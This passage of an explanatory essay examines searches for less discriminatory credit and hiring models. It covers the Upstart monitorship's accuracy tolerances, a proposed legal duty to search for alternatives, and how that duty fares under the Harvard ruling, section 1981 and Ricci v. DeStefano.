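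One weakness of the search was that Upstart had repayment data only for applicants who had been approved and had accepted the loan. If an earlier model had refused many Black applicants who would have repaid, Upstart would have had no repayment records showing the mistake. The same data were missing for the original model and every alternative, so the search could not detect some of the errors that a less discriminatory model would need to correct.

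### Which models counted as equivalent

The monitor also had to decide which candidates served Upstart's purposes about as well as the existing model, the baseline. Upstart measured performance with a confidential "Error Metric," on which lower scores were better. The metric combined the risks of default and early repayment and did not take race into account.

To calculate it, Upstart used a standard method called cross-validation. With five "folds", a developer divides past borrowers into five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each group has served as the test, then averages the five errors. The average is uncertain because a different division of the borrowers would give a slightly different result. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error:

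standard error = s ÷ √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the errors across the folds and k is the number of folds.

Relman Colfax calculated a standard error of 10 points for the baseline. It concluded that another set of five tests would give an average within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. It adopted the narrower range, so a model with a smaller racial gap would count as equivalent if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the baseline's.

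The monitor reasoned that Upstart had adopted the baseline model knowing that the model's error might be 10 points higher than measured, so Upstart could hardly argue that an alternative likely to perform within the same range would fail to meet its needs. The monitor also relied on the commentary to Regulation B then in force, under which the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

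Upstart preferred to test two models on the same groups of borrowers and look at the difference between the models' results for each group. Hypothetical results show why the choice of method matters.

| Error on each test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

The baseline's standard error here is about 7 points, and the alternative is only 5 points worse on average, so the monitor's method would treat the two as equivalent. But the alternative did worse on every test, and Upstart's method would count it as less accurate.

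Upstart has the better statistical argument. Much of the variation in the table arises because some groups of borrowers are harder to predict than others, which affects both models alike. The monitor correctly replied that even a real difference in accuracy may be too small to matter to a business, but the standard error doesn't measure business importance. If the monitor had used 15 folds, as Upstart did, its range would have shrunk to about 5 points with no change in the loans. Upstart also usually required a new model to improve the error by at least one point before replacing the old one, which suggests that differences much smaller than 10 points mattered to it.

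### Two alternatives and an impasse

Most of the candidates were too inaccurate or did not improve the approval ratio enough. Relman Colfax focused on two, Model 2 and Model 4, and tested their racial effects on 100,000 applicants from early 2021.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range | Yes | No |
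| Within the 20-point range | Yes | Yes |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher; figure not published | Higher than under Model 2, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The improvements in the ratio were statistically significant under both models, but the public report does not give their size. Readers can therefore assess each alternative's drawbacks more precisely than its potential benefits for Black applicants.

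The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It predicted default as well as the baseline did, which suggests that its extra error came mainly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who went on to default, but it was less likely to misclassify reliable borrowers as defaulters.

The estimated losses in profit assume that the baseline's predictions are correct, so any model that departs from them can look worse than it is. The monitor found that the baseline predicted too many defaults. Still, the monitor conceded that a court might treat the expected loss as evidence that the alternatives did not meet Upstart's needs. Upstart would have collected more in fees because more applicants would have accepted loans, while its partners would have borne the direct loss.

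The monitor also tested whether small differences in accuracy last. It trained a simplified baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets.

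This result supports the monitor's view that a difference seen in testing may nearly disappear in use. But the experiment covered only one later quarter. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs the alternative should omit, so information from the test period influenced its design.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. Instead, in September 2022, it recommended that Upstart use the same methods for future updates. Upstart adopted most of them, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search and the protections for other groups, but it refused to treat a model as equivalent merely because its error fell within the monitor's range. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart argued that it depends on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

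The two sides could not agree on another standard, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. The monitor warned that lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt less discriminatory models if each one had to match the baseline exactly. Developers build the baseline to do well on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse on it. Upstart said its stricter approach could still substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

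Upstart also developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and gives the first one feedback to reduce them. It planned to use this method against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Information about race affects training more directly in this method than in the monitor's search, even if the finished model does not use race as an input. Upstart therefore objected to losing accuracy, not to considering race during development.

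### Do such alternatives almost always exist?

Black and colleagues cite the monitorship as evidence that their theory of model multiplicity works in practice, and write that the monitor found several viable alternatives. The monitor was prepared to recommend only one, Model 2, which counted as equally accurate only under a standard that Upstart rejected. The monitor did not report finding a less discriminatory model that matched the baseline on Upstart's own test. It wrote in its final report that, in its experience, some trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common.

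This does not refute the theory, since an equally accurate model may exist even if a limited search misses it. But the claim that alternatives almost always exist depends heavily on how much less accurate a model may be and still count as equivalent. Model 2 qualified as an alternative for Upstart with a tolerance of 10 points, but would not have with a tolerance of 4.

Defining an alternative so that useless models don't qualify is also hard. Suppose a lender knows which of 1,000 past applicants repaid. Someone could write a rule that approves exactly those people by name. The rule would be perfectly accurate on past applicants, and its racial gap might be smaller than that of the lender's model, but it could not assess anyone new. A fair comparison needs held-out data, meaning records that nobody used to build or choose the models.

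In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will not work, and that the legal test must also include a standard of reasonableness. They identify mathematical and computational limits on a company's search for alternatives, but offer evidence that these limits are weak. Raghavan and Barocas are not opponents of model multiplicity, a term they helped introduce.

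Even a usable model may have a small gap on test data only by chance. Consider a lender comparing 100 models, each of which would approve 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants in the long run, a true gap of 20 percentage points. In a test on 800 white and 200 Black applicants, the measured gap has a standard error of about 4 points. If the chance errors were independent across models, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would typically be only about 10 points. The lender would appear to have halved the disparity, but the gap among new applicants would still be about 20 points.

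Real candidate models tested on the same people tend to share their chance errors, so the illusion would usually be smaller, but it would not disappear, and searching through more models makes it worse. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call this danger "D-hacking" in a 2024 paper of that name. The term comes from p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report only the ones that look statistically significant. A company might do the same with models, deliberately or without realizing it. Black and colleagues therefore recommend testing reductions in disparity as rigorously as accuracy, for instance on additional held-out data.

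Chance was probably a smaller problem for Upstart's monitor because its sample included 100,000 applicants. If a tenth of them were Black, the standard error of the gap in approval rates would be about half a percentage point. The monitor also repeatedly resampled the data to check that the improvements in the approval ratio were statistically significant.

However, a large sample does not protect against changes in who applies. By the monitor's calculations, Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than white applicants in early 2021. A year later, Upstart's figures showed a lower rate for Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Changes to the model or differences in the calculations could explain some of that reversal, but it shows why one successful test may not be enough. The experiment on 2019 loans compared only the models' accuracy, and the monitor did not report whether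 the alternative's smaller racial gap had also lasted.

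## The proposed duty to search and the argument that it survives the ruling

Upstart let a monitor look for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) to its model because it had signed an agreement with two advocacy groups. Most lenders have no such agreement. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, propose a legal duty. Firms in credit, housing and employment would have to make a reasonable search for LDAs before deploying a model with a disparate impact, and adopt a suitable one if they found it. No court had considered such a duty when they published the proposal in 2024.

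### What a firm would have to do

In a disparate impact case, the claimant usually has to find an alternative to the disputed practice. Black and colleagues think this makes little sense when that practice is a model. A rejected applicant would need the model, its training data, a record of the choices its developers made, and the expertise and computing time to build something better. The developer already has all of this and routinely compares candidate models for accuracy, so comparing their racial effects as well adds little work.

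They would therefore make the search part of the defendant's justification, the second step of the case. Title VII requires an employer to show that a practice is consistent with "business necessity", and the housing and credit rules of the time used similar words. They argue that a model is hardly necessary if a modest search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller racial gap.

Some older legal authority supports this reading. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), as Black and colleagues recount, a federal appeals court held that an employer cannot prove necessity if an acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court later described proving an alternative as the claimant's burden, but it did not expressly disapprove *Lorillard*. In 1978 four federal agencies told employers to look for less harmful alternatives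 whenever they validate a hiring test, that is, gather evidence that it measures what the job requires. There is less support outside employment. Black and colleagues thought HUD would probably have to amend its housing regulation to recognize the duty, and they urged the CFPB to clarify its credit rules. Both agencies have since moved in the opposite direction.

A firm under this duty would collect or estimate applicants' race and other protected characteristics, test its model for disparate impact before and after deployment, search for alternatives, and have a procedure for deciding when to adopt one. It would also record why it stopped searching. Regulation B generally barred lenders from asking about race outside the mortgage market, so many lenders would have to estimate it, as Upstart did.

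How much searching is reasonable would depend on its cost, on which methods research has shown to work, and on the size of the disparity. Black and colleagues mention a vendor, FairPlay, that found no suitable alternatives for lenders in 100 searches but found some in 300. Some searches are cheap. For example, a lender could train separate models to predict 12, 16 and 20 weeks of missed payments, then compare their accuracy and racial gaps. The money a firm had already spent on a model would not excuse an avoidable disparity.

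The duty would not require a firm to equalize selection rates or to find the least discriminatory model, which may be impossible. A diligent search also would not excuse using a model that nobody should use. The paper gives the example of tenant screening based on criminal, eviction and credit records, and argues that these records are so marked by past discrimination that choosing a slightly fairer model would not cure the problem.

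### How a lawsuit would run

Suppose the lender in the earlier example uses Model A and rejects a Black applicant, who then sues. She would first point to the gap between the model's selection rates for Black and white applicants. The lender would then have to show that the model serves a legitimate need, defend its choice of performance measure, and prove that it made a reasonable search. It might produce records of tests with different sets of inputs, and she could reply that it skipped easy comparisons.

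Records showing that the lender found Model B and rejected it would count against the lender, which would have to prove that business necessity required Model A. It might cite Model B's ten additional defaults. Black and colleagues want courts to examine such reasons closely, because a firm that defines performance as net revenue could rule out almost any alternative. The firm would also have to justify its tolerance, ε, which Upstart and its monitor could not agree on.

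Even if the lender's search was reasonable, the applicant could win by producing a workable alternative that the lender had missed and then refused to adopt. The authors add that such a refusal might itself suggest discriminatory intent.

Matthew Scherer and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from multiplicity in 2019. Because no method guarantees finding the least discriminatory model, they thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for the past effects of missing one. They believed a claimant should win only by showing that the employer had considered an alternative and rejected it, although a court could order any employer to change its model for the future. Under that rule, however, an employer could avoid liability for past effects by not looking for alternatives. Black and colleagues would make failing to look a ground for liability.

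But a firm that searches, finds Model B and adopts it will have records showing that it did so to narrow a racial gap. A white applicant rejected under Model B could cite the Harvard ruling and use those records as evidence of race discrimination.

### Four premises

Black and colleagues anticipate this objection. Their answer has four premises:

1. The Equal Protection Clause does not bind private firms, and the civil rights statutes that do bind them already require them to avoid needless disparate impact.
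2. Strict scrutiny is aimed at racial classifications used in decisions about individuals, and a developer comparing models makes no such decision.
3. No single model is correct, so choosing one with a smaller racial gap does not displace anyone from a place they were entitled to.
4. Pursuing racial equity through neutral means has long been lawful.

### Private firms and section 1981

The first premise is right about the Constitution, but the statutes the authors discuss are not the only ones that bind private firms. Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives all persons the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. The Supreme Court has held that it binds private parties, protects white people as well as Black people, and bans only intentional discrimination. Loans, leases and jobs all involve contracts. Because section 1981 does not cover disparate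 impact, it cannot support a duty to search, but a white applicant could use it to sue a firm that conducted such a search.

In August 2023, shortly after Edward Blum's group won the Harvard case, another of his groups, the American Alliance for Equal Rights, sued an Atlanta venture capital firm under section 1981. The firm, the Fearless Fund, ran a contest for $20,000 grants that was open only to businesses at least 51% owned by Black women. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, voted 2–1 to block the contest while the case continued. The majority held that the contest involved a contract and probably violated section 1981. It rejected the defense that the contest was a lawful remedy for past exclusion, because the rules shut out everyone who was not a Black woman. The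 fund ended the contest in a settlement in September 2024.

Being private therefore did not protect the Fearless Fund. But its rules classified entrants by race, whereas a lender using Model B accepts applications from everyone and applies the same criteria to each. To extend the decision to that lender, a court would have to treat the choice of a race-blind model as intentional discrimination. The plaintiff would also have to prove that he would not have lost the contract but for race, which the Supreme Court required of section 1981 plaintiffs in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020).

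The other half of the premise, that the statutes already require firms to avoid needless disparate impact, is less secure now than it was in 2024. It still holds for employment, but the CFPB rejected it for credit in its 2026 rule.

The premise also applies to only half of the proposal. Black and colleagues want new regulations to require searches and courts to demand them in lawsuits. A private firm that searches on its own initiative is not a government actor, but a legislature or agency that orders the search is one. Opponents can challenge that order under the Equal Protection Clause even if they cannot challenge the firm.

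### Removing bias and affirmative action

The second premise comes from Pauline Kim's 2022 article *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Kim, who also co-wrote the proposal, was responding to scholars who hoped to defend fairness methods as a kind of affirmative action. Jason Bent had concluded that an employer that adds a race-aware fairness constraint to a model commits disparate treatment unless it can justify the constraint. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang thought that such methods risked violating the Equal Protection Clause. Kim replied that a court should first ask whether the developer has discriminated against anyone at all, a step she thought these scholars had skipped. In her view, only a developer who has discriminated needs a special justification.

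Kim draws the distinction from cases in which people considered race without discriminating. In 2000, a federal court in Texas rejected a challenge to the race question on the census because collecting information differs from using it to classify people. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants and hired a woman, and a man who had wanted the job sued. The wider search had probably reduced his chances, but the appeals court held that facing more competitors was not a legal injury. There was no evidence that the employer had based the final decision on anything except qualifications.

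Affirmative action, as courts use the term, goes further. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers and planned to do so until their share of skilled jobs at the plant, then 1.83%, roughly matched their 39% share of the local workforce. Kaiser turned down Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black workers it accepted. The Supreme Court upheld the program, but Kaiser had to justify it. The Court reasoned that the program was meant to break down segregation, was temporary, and still allowed white workers to advance.

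By contrast, a developer might discover that supervisors had rated Black employees below equally productive colleagues, and might then drop those ratings from the training data. White applicants might lose an advantage as a result, but Kim argues that they had no right to an unfair advantage. A developer can also remove bias by changing what the model predicts. Kim cites a health care model that directed extra help to patients with high expected spending. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. When researchers had the model predict chronic conditions instead, it remained highly predictive and the racial disparity shrank substantially.

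At the other extreme, a developer might rank applicants within each racial group and accept the same percentage of each. Kim thinks this is probably unlawful because it uses race to set the distribution of results. Automated methods that keep removing inputs or altering a model until a disparity disappears fall in between. Kim considers a developer who seems to want proportional results for their own sake more vulnerable to legal challenge than one who can explain why each change makes the model fairer.

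By that standard, the lender's reason for choosing Model B matters. Model A refuses 58% of the Black applicants who would repay and 7% of the white applicants who would. Model B refuses 33% and 11% of these groups. The lender could say it chose Model B because it treats creditworthy applicants more evenly. That is a better explanation than preferring its final approval rates, although Model B wrongly refuses more white applicants.

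Black and colleagues apply the distinction to the Harvard ruling. Harvard's admissions officers knew each applicant's race when they read the file, and for some applicants race changed the decision. A developer tests candidate models on the records of past applicants, whose applications have already been decided. The chosen model then scores new applicants without being given their race.

This difference should be enough to show that model choice is not a racial classification. But it does not settle whether the choice violates the separate rule against discriminatory purpose, which also applies to race-neutral rules. Someone who picks Model B for its smaller gap is picking it because of its racial effect.

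One authority Kim cites is *Rothe Development v. Department of Defense* (2016), in which a federal appeals court considered a program for small businesses whose owners had suffered racial or ethnic prejudice or cultural bias. The court held that lawmakers may act with an awareness of race without triggering strict scrutiny if the law contains no racial classification and has no discriminatory purpose. The decision helps a developer only if wanting to narrow a racial gap does not count as a discriminatory purpose.

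Kim accepts that a bad purpose can make a race-blind model unlawful. A developer who used racial data to find proxies for a disfavored group, then built a model to exclude its members, would be discriminating even though race was not an input to the model. The argument for Model B must therefore treat correcting an unjustified disparity as a different kind of purpose from excluding people. That distinction seems right in ordinary moral terms, but the Supreme Court scrutinizes racial classifications just as strictly when the motive is benign, and an opponent will say the Court should be equally strict about neutral rules with racial aims.

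Kim wrote while the Harvard case was pending and considered how it might affect this distinction. Kim thought it possible but unlikely that the Court would rule that any consideration of race triggers strict scrutiny, because such a ruling would unsettle large parts of civil rights law. Kim thought a narrower decision about higher education was more likely. The Court did not issue the sweeping ruling Kim feared, but it did not endorse the distinction either.

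### The 20 white applicants

In the earlier example, Model B approves 20 fewer white applicants than Model A. In the simplest case, it approves 580 of the 600 whom Model A approves and refuses the other 20, all of whom would have repaid. Do those 20 applicants have a complaint?

Roberts held that race worked as a negative at Harvard because admissions are zero-sum. Lending is not zero-sum, at least when the lender has money to spare. Under Model B the lender makes more loans in total, so the 40 additional Black borrowers do not take money from the 20 people who would have received loans only under Model A. Those 20 people still go without loans, however. An employer with one vacancy is closer to Harvard's position.

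Black and colleagues reply that nobody can legitimately expect a lender to use one particular model when several work equally well. They read the Harvard majority as assuming that racial preferences had overridden measures of merit that should have decided admission. If Models A and B are equally accurate, choosing Model B does not override a better model. And since the 20 belong to the test data, the lender has already decided their applications, so the choice could only hurt future applicants like them.

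Kim adds that individual predictions are unstable even when nobody considers fairness. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson found that removing one person from the training data could change the predictions for other people, affecting up to 7% of the data in some settings. A refusal may therefore result as much from chance as from any choice the developer made. Kim concludes that considering race during development usually changes an applicant's odds of success, and that nobody can easily say what would have happened otherwise.

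Bent thinks the answer is easy to find by removing the fairness constraint, running the model again and seeing whether the applicant's result changes. Kim objects that the developer might have built many different models without the constraint. This objection is good when a developer compares a large group of candidate models and has no favorite. It is weaker when the lender built Model A first, measured its racial gap and only then looked for something better, because the lender's own records show which model it would have used. This situation is common because an LDA is, by definition, less discriminatory than some baseline model.

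Kim also rejects a simpler test, in which a court changes the applicant's race and checks whether the model's output changes. Kim argues that the court should instead compare the result with what would have happened if the designers had not considered race. A lender defending Model B would prefer the simpler test, since a model without race as an input always passes it. Under Kim's test, the court might find that the lender would have used Model A, particularly if that model was more profitable. If the lender would otherwise have picked one of the models at random, each of the 20 lost an even chance of a loan.

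Lack of entitlement does not rule out discrimination either. Nobody was entitled to a place at Harvard. An employer who draws lots among equally qualified candidates but leaves out the white ones discriminates against them, though none had a right to the job. The third premise therefore depends on the second. The 20 have a claim only if choosing Model B is racial discrimination. If it is, the existence of many good models may make their loss harder to prove, but it does not make the lender's reason lawful.

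Black and colleagues apply their reply to changes that affect only future applicants, which can include replacing a model already in use. They distinguish such changes from what New Haven, Connecticut, did when it discarded the results of a firefighters' exam that candidates had already taken. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 for doing so.

### Racial goals and neutral means

For the fourth premise, Black and colleagues rely on statements by conservative justices. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Richmond v. Croson* (1989) that a state could favor small or new businesses in public contracting to help people whom discrimination had excluded from it. In *Parents Involved* (2007), a case about assigning pupils to schools by race, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that school boards could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with the racial makeup of neighborhoods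 in mind. He thought such measures were unlikely to require strict scrutiny. Kennedy also wrote for the majority in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that housing authorities could use race-neutral tools to promote diversity.

Kim also cites the Texas law that guaranteed students in the top tenth of each high school class a place at the state university. Legislators passed it to increase racial diversity after a court had barred the university from considering race. Because many Texas high schools are segregated, the plan brought in more Black and Hispanic students. The Supreme Court discussed it in *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2013) without suggesting that it was suspect.

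Black and colleagues borrow terms from the legal scholar Sonja Starr to describe the pattern. "Means-colorblindness" requires a government to pursue its goals without classifying people by race. "Ends-colorblindness" would also forbid the government to notice a racial disparity and try to reduce it with race-neutral tools. On their reading, the Harvard ruling enforced means-colorblindness but did not adopt ends-colorblindness.

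These precedents help the argument, but each has limited authority. Scalia and Kennedy wrote the 1989 and 2007 passages in separate opinions, which do not bind lower courts. *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the Fair Housing Act, and nobody in *Fisher* had challenged the Texas plan. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that legislators had adopted that plan with race in mind. The passages show that justices across the Court long accepted race-conscious planning, but none of the passages is a holding that officials may choose a neutral rule for its racial effects. Appeals courts have since faced that question in suits over selective high schools, and in 2026 the Justice Department took a view contrary to the authors'.

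Choosing a model also differs from choosing a school site. A school board has a handful of possible sites and only a rough idea of who will enroll, while a developer can test hundreds of models and see the racial result of each before choosing. That precision makes it easier to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, but also to aim for a particular racial result, which Roberts condemned as racial balancing.

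The authors answer that their duty sets no racial target and requires only a reasonable search. But they also expect a firm to search again whenever it retrains its model or sees a change in disparate impact. A critic could compare this with Harvard's continual attention to racial shares. The firm's best defense would be a record of selection rates that vary from year to year because the firm never tried to hold them at a chosen level.

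### Training a model to equalize selection rates

Black and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to maximize accuracy and minimize disparity at the same time "can raise unresolved legal questions", because the training often requires each past applicant's race. Scholars disagree about when this amounts to disparate treatment. Black and colleagues still recommend such training where appropriate, but they base their proposal on a broader search in which developers use race only to test and compare candidate models.

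In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The paper suggests adding a measure of racial disparity to the software that tunes a model's settings. Such software can train a candidate model, measure its accuracy and racial gap, use the results to pick new settings, and repeat. No candidate learns from anyone's race, but the measured gaps help determine which candidates the software builds next. If the software continues until the gap is gone, the process closely resembles the automated methods whose legality Kim considers uncertain.

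The proposal also has a more cautious version, in which the developer looks for accurate models first and uses disparity only to break ties among them. This version is easier to defend as a choice between finished models, but it will tend to find smaller reductions in disparity because the developer compares only models that the search for accuracy produced.

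## The New Haven firefighters' exam and replacing a model already in use

Suppose the lender had already been using Model A for two years when it measured the racial gap and found Model B. If it switched, it would be dropping a selection method because of results it had seen. The leading case on this is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding its firefighters' exam results. The decision interprets Title VII, so it governs employers directly and lenders only by analogy.

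### The exams and the ruling

In 2003 New Haven held exams to decide which firefighters could be promoted to lieutenant or captain over the next two years. Under civil service rules and a union contract, a written part counted for 60% of the score and an oral part for 40%. The city announced the format, named the study materials and gave candidates three months to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *Race Discrimination and the Supreme Court* (2010) gives the results.

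| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ranked high enough for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% | 10 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | 7 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 2 |

City officials held public meetings on whether to certify the results. Some firefighters called the exams discriminatory and threatened to sue if the city used them, while others threatened to sue if it did not. The city refused to certify the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

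New Haven said it had been trying to avoid a disparate impact suit. The trial court held that this motive was not an intent to discriminate. It also thought the city had treated everyone alike, since all the candidates took the same exams and the city discarded everyone's results. An appeals court affirmed in one paragraph.

The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defense. This was so even though the city had discarded everyone's results. A developer therefore cannot assume that an action is lawful under Title VII merely because it applies to people of every race.

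Kennedy took the defense from constitutional cases. An employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. It does not have to prove an actual violation, but fear of a lawsuit is not enough. The gap in pass rates was enough for Black and Hispanic candidates to start a disparate impact case, but New Haven would have lost only if the exams were not job-related and consistent with business necessity, or if the city had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. The Court found no strong basis in evidence for either.

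One proposed alternative would have counted the written part for 30% and the oral part for 70%, putting two Black candidates in contention for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy replied that nobody had shown this weighting to be equally valid. He added that changing the formula might well have violated the 1991 ban on altering employment test scores because of race. Yet a 30/70 formula is just as race-blind as a 60/40 one. This part of the opinion comes closest to addressing the replacement of one neutral model with another, and it is unfavorable to an employer that has already scored its candidates.

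Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, saw no conflict between the two halves of Title VII. She would have let an employer drop a test if the employer had good cause to think business necessity did not justify the test, and she thought New Haven had ample cause. In November 2009 the trial court ordered officials to promote the firefighters who had sued.

### Why timing mattered

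Kennedy also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, "how to design that test or practice in order to provide a fair opportunity" for everyone, regardless of race. New Haven's test designers had done so by surveying a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when preparing the written exam and by putting minority assessors on every oral panel. *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that the Court seemed to approve of both steps.

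The city was in a different position after the exam, because particular people had worked for results they now had. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid someone to record the study materials. Benjamin Vargas had given up a part-time job to study, and his wife had taken leave from hers. Kennedy wrote that the injury came partly from the "high, and justified, expectations" of candidates who had taken part on the city's terms.

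A high score does not always create such an expectation. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), an interview panel gave Paul Johnson 75 points and Diane Joyce 73, and a California county agency promoted Joyce under an affirmative action plan that took sex into account. The Supreme Court held that Johnson had no firmly rooted expectation of the job. The agency did not have to promote the highest scorer, whereas New Haven had committed in advance to using its candidates' ranking.

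Kennedy's description of the expectation can be read in two ways, however. He wrote that once an employer has made its criteria clear, it may not discard the results and upset an employee's "legitimate expectation not to be judged on the basis of race". If the expectation depends on the employer having made its criteria clear, the rule protects people who relied on an announced process. If it is simply an expectation not to be judged on the basis of race, every future applicant has it too, and timing matters much less.

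The distinction between designing a test and acting on its results is also harder to apply to models. New Haven's test designers could only guess how each group would score, but a developer can see a finished model's results by race before anyone new applies. Kennedy's passage on design clearly covers removing questions that put one group at an unfair disadvantage. It is less clear whether the passage also covers choosing Model B because of its measured selection rates, since Kennedy was describing fair opportunity and said nothing about choosing a test for its results.

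### How far the decision reaches

The Court started from the premise that discarding the exam was disparate treatment unless disparate impact law justified it. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), the constitutional scholar Richard Primus calls this "the Ricci premise" and sets out three ways to read it.

On the general reading, correcting a disparate impact always conflicts with the ban on disparate treatment, because it requires acting on racial results. Primus considers this reading plausible and probably fatal to disparate impact law. Within Title VII, one provision can serve as an exception to another. But the ban on disparate treatment means much the same as the Equal Protection Clause, and a statute cannot make an exception to the Constitution.

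Justice Antonin Scalia came close to this position in a concurrence. The Court had decided the case under Title VII alone, which Scalia said merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection. He reasoned that the federal government may not discriminate by race, so it may not require employers to do so either. But disparate impact law, he wrote, places "a racial thumb on the scales" by often requiring employers to evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and make decisions because of those outcomes. Scalia left the question open but predicted that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection will be waged sooner or later". His argument is a stronger objection to a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models than to a voluntary search.

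Under the institutional reading, the freedom to consider race depends on who is acting. Judges need some of that freedom to remedy discrimination, but giving it to public employers is risky because they face political pressures. A court could then order a city to replace a biased model even if the city could not do so on its own initiative. That would be awkward, since Kennedy wrote that the new standard left "ample room" for voluntary compliance.

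On the visible-victims reading, New Haven erred by harming "determinate and visible innocent third parties". Most remedies for disparate impact spread the burden among people nobody can identify. Primus admits that many people will find this distinction unprincipled, because a racial motive is no better or worse when the people it harms are hard to identify. He still thinks the distinction may be defensible, and notes that earlier equal protection cases had already drawn it.

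After *Inclusive Communities* upheld disparate impact claims in housing, Primus (2015) concluded in *Of Visible Race-Consciousness and Institutional Role* that the general reading was unlikely to prevail. That reading still has supporters. *Reading Ricci*, a critical article in the UCLA Law Review, also interprets the decision as covering every form of attention to race. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted a similar view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

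Models make the visible-victims reading harder to apply. If a lender keeps a copy of Model A after switching to Model B, anyone with access to both can run them on each new applicant and list the white applicants who were denied a loan because of the change. Those people are identifiable, but unlike Ricci and Vargas, they never prepared for Model A or received a result from it. A court would have to decide whether being identifiable is enough or whether the person must also have relied on the old method.

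### Correcting a model after the fact

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned developers that if an agency runs a model and then corrects its results because of a disparate impact, a court will analyze the correction as the Supreme Court analyzed New Haven's decision in *Ricci*. They also suggested that the law may stop an organization from revising a process once it has found discrimination in the results. They advised building nondiscrimination into the first version, because the Court had accepted New Haven's efforts at the design stage.

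The two warnings differ in scope. Correcting results means changing outcomes for people the model has already scored, as New Haven did, while revising a process can mean changing outcomes only for future applicants. The facts of *Ricci* do not show that changing outcomes only for future applicants is unlawful.

Kim (2017) made this objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. Kim imagines an employer that uses a model to pick the top 10% of applicants for call center jobs. After some months, the employer finds that unjustified inputs cause the model to screen out a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and it changes the model. Future applicants had no right to the old criteria, and Kim doubts that anyone could credibly claim to have relied on one version of an opaque algorithm. The change is therefore not disparate treatment, and the employer does not need a strong basis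 in evidence. Kim also argues that if developers could fix only the first version, they would have no remedy for biases that appear once a model is in use.

Kim's strongest precedent is *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Mark Maraschiello, a white officer, scored highest on a 2006 promotion exam, but in 2008 Buffalo replaced the list based on that exam with one based on a new exam. He declined to take the new exam and sued when he was not promoted. The court held that even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results, a general overhaul of its requirements was not the kind of race-based action at issue in *Ricci*. According to a legal report from ICMA, an association of local government managers, the white candidate who had ranked second on the old list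 came first on the new exam and got the promotion.

Kim also cites *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010). A white firefighter near the top of a promotion list lost his chance because the list expired while city lawyers were reviewing complaints from minority firefighters. The court found no discriminatory intent and said that employers should be able to examine their own practices without violating Title VII.

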